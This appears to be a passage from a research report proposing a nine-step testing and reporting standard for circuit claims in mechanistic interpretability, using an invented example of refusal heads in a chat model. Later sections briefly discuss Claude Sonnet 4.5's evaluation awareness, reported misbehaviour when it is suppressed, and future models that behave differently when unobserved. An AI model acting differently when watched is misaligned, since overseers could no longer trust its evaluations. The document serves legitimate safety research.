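Natural flaws offer some evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, descriptions of its activity suggested that it was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The descriptions helped explain an unplanned flaw, but the researchers already knew about the behaviour, so the case does not show that they would have detected it. A stronger test would give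 investigators older models with accidental flaws that they had never heard of.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. Mahale quotes the consolidated text of July 2026, which includes that year's amendments. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures people need to interpret the system's outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

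None of these passages mentions circuits. A provider could plausibly describe a system's general logic by explaining its inputs, its training and how it turns scores into decisions. The quoted text lets providers choose their source of such evidence, though Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious one. Developers of general-purpose models such as Claude have a separate Code of Practice under the Act.

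If a provider chooses to file a circuit, a second analyst should be able to reach the same conclusion. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if at least 80% of reasonable specifications lead to it, or 90% or 95% under stricter versions of the rule. GPT-2 small's name circuit fails even the 80% threshold. Even when Mahale reduced the explanation owed to an affected person to a choice between two statements, only 72.9% of specifications led to the more common one.

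A rule requiring analysts to agree would screen out unstable claims, but analysts can agree on a false claim. The rule is least useful for claims that a dangerous mechanism is absent, because analysts who all miss the mechanism still agree. A filing that reports no such mechanism would also need to state how often the same search detects one when it is present.

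## A testing and reporting standard

No single test catches every error described so far. A large sample does not fix a circular analysis, and analysts who agree may have made the same mistake. Several groups have proposed parts of a standard for circuit research, and the nine steps below arrange those parts in an order a researcher could follow. The order is this report's own, as is every pass mark without a named source. Nobody has tried the whole sequence on a real circuit.

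| Step | Error it guards against | Rough cost | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and what would refute it | Measuring one thing and claiming another | A few hours | Lin and Liu; *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
| 2. Fix prompts, metric and settings in advance | Choosing the analysis by its result | A day or two | Medicine and psychology |
| 3. Find the circuit on one dataset, test it on another | Circular analysis | A second set of prompts | Brain imaging; pass mark new |
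| 4. Compare with named null models | Mistaking chance for a mechanism | Twenty or more extra searches | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; Shi and colleagues |
| 5. Resample the prompts | Relying on too small a sample | Little, if the scores for each prompt are saved | Méloux and colleagues |
| 6. Vary the settings | A result that depends on one analyst's choices | Dozens of searches | Mahale |
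| 7. Intervene to test the causal role | Inferring a function from activity | A few thousand runs | Lan and colleagues; pass marks new |
| 8. Report every explanation that survives | Presenting one of several explanations as the only one | At least one more search | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; repeat search new |
| 9. Have another team repeat the work | A result peculiar to one team or network | Weeks, and perhaps a new training run | Genetics, adapted here |

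None of the published proposals is settled. Méloux and colleagues call their stability threshold tentative and say the field needs to discuss it. Mahale has applied the rule about settings to only one task in one model. The papers by Lin and Liu, by Lan and colleagues, and by the dead-salmon team are position papers, which argue for a practice without showing that it improves results. The tests by Shi and colleagues have the most supporting evidence, because the team tried them on six circuits, including two it knew to be correct.

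### Stating the claim and fixing the analysis

In an invented example, a team studies a chat model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer. The model refuses 96% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. After some patching, the team announces that "these twelve heads produce refusal".

"Produce" is ambiguous. It could mean that the heads are enough to cause a refusal, that the model cannot refuse without them, or that they do a particular job, such as recognising harm. The team means the first two, so it rewrites the claim: "When this model refuses a harmful request in English, these twelve heads carry enough information about the harm to cause the refusal, and the model needs them to refuse." It then lists three results that would refute this:

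- With every other head patched, the twelve make the model refuse fewer than half of harmful requests.
- With the twelve patched, the model still refuses more than 20% of harmful requests.
- Patching twelve random heads does about as much damage.

A claim passes the first step if an outsider could tell from the text alone which results would count against it. Lin and Liu would also have the team list its assumptions. The main one here is that no other group of heads can do the same job.

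Next, the team writes pairs of requests that differ only in whether they are harmful, such as "How do I open the lock on my neighbour's door?" and "How do I open the lock on my own door?" It sets aside 1,000 pairs from 25 templates to find the circuit and 600 pairs from 15 other templates to test it. Half of the test pairs concern physical harm, including weapons and break-ins, and half concern fraud and privacy.

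The choice of metric can decide the result. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical audit of a model that reads patients' descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The auditors find no problems with the prompts, baselines or reruns, but the original study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". That probability can rise because some irrelevant word becomes less likely, even if the probability of "not urgent" rises just as much. When the auditors switch to the logit difference between the two labels, several supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect, and the central claim fails.

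The refusal team therefore also uses a difference, the logits of words that typically begin a refusal minus those of words that typically begin a helpful answer. It holds back a second metric, the share of requests that the model refuses in its full written answer. To pass the second step, the team publishes its plan with a timestamp before the main run and discloses its pilot work, which was patching on 50 prompts. None of those prompts can appear in the test set.

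### New prompts and null models

The claim passes the third step. The team finds its twelve heads on the first set of templates, where their faithfulness is 0.91. On the 15 new templates, their faithfulness is 0.84, above the pass mark of 0.8 that the team set in advance. On the held-back metric, the twelve heads make the model refuse 81% of the harmful test requests when every other head is set to its value from the matched harmless request.

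The team uses the first null model to test whether the search would find such heads even if harm had nothing to do with it. They build 20 datasets in which both requests in each pair are harmless, such as questions about "my front door" and "my back door". These datasets serve the same purpose as scans of resting volunteers in brain imaging. The team repeats the whole search on each dataset and records the highest score of any head. The highest of those 20 scores is 0.06, and the weakest of the twelve refusal heads scores 0.11, so p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

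The second null model tests whether it matters which twelve heads the team picked. Shi and colleagues compare a circuit with 100 random ones to test whether it is more faithful than at least 90% of all such circuits. The circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to establish that at the 5% level. The refusal heads beat all 100 random sets from the same five layers, but this test is easy because a random set contains only about one of the twelve on average. A harder version keeps nine of the twelve and swaps the other three for random heads. The original set beats 97 of 100 such sets, so it passes.

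Researchers should choose tests that a circuit can pass only if there is positive evidence for it. In two of the stricter tests by Shi and colleagues, equivalence and independence, a circuit passes when the test fails to detect a problem. A small sample makes a pass more likely, and the team did not measure how often the tests miss a real problem.

### Resampling and changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. For two sets of twelve heads, sharing eleven gives an index of 0.85 and sharing ten gives 0.71, so most pairs of resamples must differ by no more than one head. A researcher whose circuit falls below the threshold can still publish it but should warn readers that its structure is unreliable.

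The refusal team resamples whole templates instead of single prompts, because it wants its result to generalise to new wordings. Ten heads appear in all 100 resamples, and the other two appear in 64 each. The mean index is about 0.83, so the circuit passes even though two of its heads are each missing from more than a third of the resamples. Readers learn more from a published figure for how often each head appears than from the average.

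This step takes almost no computation if the team has saved each head's score on each prompt, because a resample only changes which scores go into the average. But an algorithm such as ACDC would have to run again for every resample.

Mahale's rule covers the settings. The researcher lists every specification a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each choice, and writes a program that turns any circuit into a statement. The most common statement must come from at least a fraction 1 − α of the specifications, where α is the tolerated share of disagreement. The rule is practical for a regulator because nobody has to decide which settings are correct.

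The rule is more lenient than it sounds. If 80% of specifications lead to the same statement, two analysts who each choose a specification at random will disagree 32% to 36% of the time. If 95% do, the analysts will disagree about 10% of the time.

There are also two ways to pass without deserving to. One is to write a program that gives nearly every circuit the same statement. In Mahale's study, random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touched all 156 components of GPT-2 small and so always led to the same statement. Running the program on random circuits exposes this problem. The other is to leave out specifications that find no circuit. Mahale's most common statement came from 41% of the 7,561 specifications that found a circuit, but only 20% of all 15,840 that ran. It makes sense to report both figures.

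The refusal team's plan lists 60 specifications, which combine three ways of scoring heads, five replacement values, two metrics and two sets of prompts. The team's program reports "same heads" if a circuit contains at least nine of the twelve heads. All 60 specifications produce a circuit, and 51 (85%) lead to "same heads", which passes at α = 0.2 but not at 0.1. The nine exceptions all set heads to zero, which tests something different from patching. The team keeps them in the count and mentions the pattern.

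### The step that the claim fails

The team now patches the twelve heads with their values from the matched harmless requests. It predicted that the model would refuse at most 20% of the harmful test requests, but the model refuses 48%.

The result passes both controls. Patching random sets of twelve heads lowers the refusal rate by at most 4 percentage points, and patching the refusal heads barely changes the model's score on a general knowledge test. These heads clearly affect refusal, but the claim that the model needs them to refuse is false.

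A breakdown by topic suggests why:

| Harmful requests | Refused normally | Refused with the twelve heads patched |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 97% | 9% |
| Fraud and privacy | 95% | 87% |
| All | 96% | 48% |

The team noticed this split only after seeing the results, and with enough topics, one will usually look good by chance. The narrower claim, that the effect holds for physical harm, is therefore a new hypothesis that needs new data. The team writes 200 more pairs on each topic, registers the prediction and repeats the test. Refusals fall from 96% to 11% for physical harm and from 95% to 88% for fraud and privacy, so the narrower claim passes.

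The damage from removing a circuit does not by itself measure the circuit's quality. For both GPT-2 small circuits that Shi and colleagues tested, patching only the circuit did more damage than patching the entire network. This did not happen when they set the activity to zero instead. One possible reason is that a fully patched network behaves as it normally would on the altered prompt, while a partly patched one receives a mixture of signals that never occurs naturally. The standard therefore tests the circuit running alone in the third step and the model without it in the seventh.

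### Reporting what survives

The twelve heads are enough to cause refusals about fraud, but the model can refuse without them, so other components must also be able to cause these refusals. The team searches again on the fraud and privacy requests, excluding the twelve heads, and finds nine more heads with a faithfulness of 0.82 on those requests and 0.10 on physical harm. Patching both sets cuts refusals about fraud and privacy from 95% to 13%.

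*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well, and shows how a further intervention can narrow them down. In the earlier example, pathways A and B can each produce the output alone. If the researcher forces A on while the input is off, the output switches on, which an explanation containing only B fails to predict. Forcing B on instead rules out the explanation containing only A, leaving only the explanation that contains both pathways.

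The refusal team does the equivalent by copying activity from harmful requests into harmless ones about money and personal data. The model refuses 74% of these requests when the team copies in the twelve heads' activity and 69% when it copies in the nine heads' activity, so either route can cause a refusal. A third search, with all 21 heads excluded, finds no route with a faithfulness above 0.3. There may still be a route that the search cannot detect, so the team reports how many searches it ran and where it stopped.

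Finally, a second team repeats the work on another training run of the same model. Heads can't be matched by number across runs, so the team looks for heads with the same pattern of effects. It finds eleven in similar layers. Patching them cuts refusals about physical harm from 95% to 14% but leaves refusals about fraud and privacy at 86%. In another company's model, the team finds no small set of heads that has this effect.

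The surviving claim is much narrower than the original: "In two training runs of this model, about a dozen heads carry information that the model needs to refuse English requests about physical harm. In the first run, two of the twelve are uncertain, and for fraud and privacy these heads are one of at least two routes to refusal." This would matter to anyone trying to make refusals harder to bypass, because protecting only the original twelve heads would leave the second route unprotected.

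### How strict to be

A decision to release a model should meet stricter requirements than a first look at one, so the standard has levels. The levels are new proposals, except for the thresholds in steps 5 and 6.

| Step | Exploratory work | Published claim | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Label it a hypothesis | List the results that would refute it | Also state which decision depends on it |
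| 2. Plan | List everything tried | Publish before the main run | Agree it with an outside reviewer |
| 3. New data | New prompts | Faithfulness of 0.8 on new templates | The same, on templates by people trying to break the circuit |
| 4. Null models | One | p < 0.05 against each relevant one | p ≤ 0.01, which takes at least 99 null runs |
| 5. Resampling | Optional | Mean Jaccard index above 0.8 | Also, each named part in 95% of resamples |
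| 6. Settings | Report those used | 80% agreement | 95% agreement |
| 7. Intervention | Optional | The predictions hold overall | They hold for every kind of prompt covered |
| 8. Rivals | Mention known ones | One further search | Search until nothing more turns up |
| 9. Repetition | None | Release code and data | Another team, on the exact model for release |

The refusal claim would not support a release decision even in its narrow form. It had 85% agreement across settings, and two of its heads appeared in only 64% of resamples.

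*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. That is reasonable as long as people who cite the result also describe it as exploratory. The paper also excludes systems whose inputs have no fixed distribution, which makes the framework hard to apply to chatbots, because users keep asking new kinds of questions. A claim used to support a model's release should therefore name the kinds of prompt it covers, and someone should recheck it when usage changes or the developer retrains the model.

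A claim that a dangerous mechanism is *absent* needs a lenient search and a test with planted mechanisms instead of stricter thresholds.

Steps 3 to 7 and step 9 are six tests that a claim can pass or fail. If a sound claim has a 95% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, about a quarter of sound claims will fail at least one. A failure is a reason to narrow the claim and test it again on new data, as the refusal team did, but not always a reason to abandon it.

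### Does a safety tool need a mechanism?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that explaining mechanisms is the wrong goal. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following every molecule. A large model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, they argue, a far smaller model could do the same job. They add that compression discards rare cases, where many of the dangers lie. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, which they say researchers can already use to make models more honest and harder to attack.

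In a months-long study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, researchers found a group of components that seemed to perform a task, but the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders have also done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, a goal it still considers far out of reach. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems where success would be evidence of progress towards safety. Its main example is Anthropic's suppression of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which needed only a partial understanding of the model. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*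 (Nanda, 2025) adds that simple steering worked better there than more complex methods. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that he no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a strong case against demanding a complete account of a model. Their argument about terabytes is weaker against a claim about one behaviour, which may well have a short explanation even if the whole model does not. Their view that interpretability has yielded roughly nothing is also out of date, now that Anthropic uses evidence from inside its models in its safety assessments.

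*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no null model or measure of uncertainty. The DeepMind team's example shows how easily this could happen. Its post says the suppression experiment revealed that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves about 8% of the time, but this interpretation depends on Anthropic's control with random features, and even with the control the cause is uncertain.

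Researchers who claim that a tool works should therefore complete the first four steps, and also test an intervention if the tool is meant to change behaviour. They can skip the search for rival explanations, because a monitor that catches deception on new data is useful whichever features it uses. The mechanism matters when people rely on the tool in situations they cannot test, such as with a future model that behaves differently when it is not being observed.

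Others worry that the pragmatic approach will crowd out understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods carry extra overhead but compete against baselines that ignore a model's internals, so only work that improves the metric survives. One reader of the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Both arguments support funding some open-ended research, but that research should still test its claims before anyone relies on them.

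### Other objections

The field needs better methods as well as more statistics. Edge attribution patching gives some important edges a score near zero, and resampling will reproduce that mistake every time. But researchers need some way to tell whether a new method is better. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a network's activity for a given number of active features. The team thought this taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned more by testing its prediction that probes built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, and the prediction turned out to be mostly false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many of the improved methods, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding random baselines, are already statistical remedies.

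Stable circuits can still be wrong, as those for subject-verb agreement in one of the Llama models were. Stability rules out only noise in the estimate. The dead-salmon paper distinguishes three other kinds of failure: even the best available explanation fits poorly, several explanations fit equally well, or the measured quantity is not what the claim is about. Steps 3, 8 and 1 of the procedure above address these in turn. This is why the procedure has nine steps, and a high Jaccard index should never replace the other eight.

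Checklists can give false assurance, as Lan and colleagues warn. They want guidelines to set minimum requirements, and say that nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice. Researchers may also tailor their methods to pass the checks. A method that always returned the same twelve heads, whatever the prompts, would have a perfect Jaccard index. Publishing the underlying numbers makes such problems easier to notice than publishing a list of passes.

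Researchers could also test the checklist, whose thresholds are so far only educated guesses. Lan and colleagues mention InterpBench, a collection of 86 transformers with known circuits. Researchers could run the procedure on the correct circuits and on plausible wrong ones, then count how many of each pass. If many wrong circuits passed, the thresholds would need to change.

Strict rules might also slow a young field. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines can start small and change as researchers learn, and that general techniques such as activation patching are likely to last even if particular tools do not. They cite biologists' agreement on the minimum information to report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. Lin and Liu answer a similar objection by noting that they only ask authors who make causal claims to state what their interventions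 already assume.

The standard requires a modest amount of computation, at least for a circuit of heads. In the refusal example, one exact search takes about a million short runs, one for each of 1,024 heads on each of 1,000 pairs. The 20 null datasets require 20 such searches, and the 60 specifications require only about ten because the metrics can share runs and the gradient-based scores take little computation. At 100 runs a second, the total of about 31 million would take three and a half days. Writing good prompts and finding another team would take much longer. All this work is hard to justify for every blog post about an interesting head, but it is small compared with the harm of releasing a dangerous model based on a circuit that nobody had checked.
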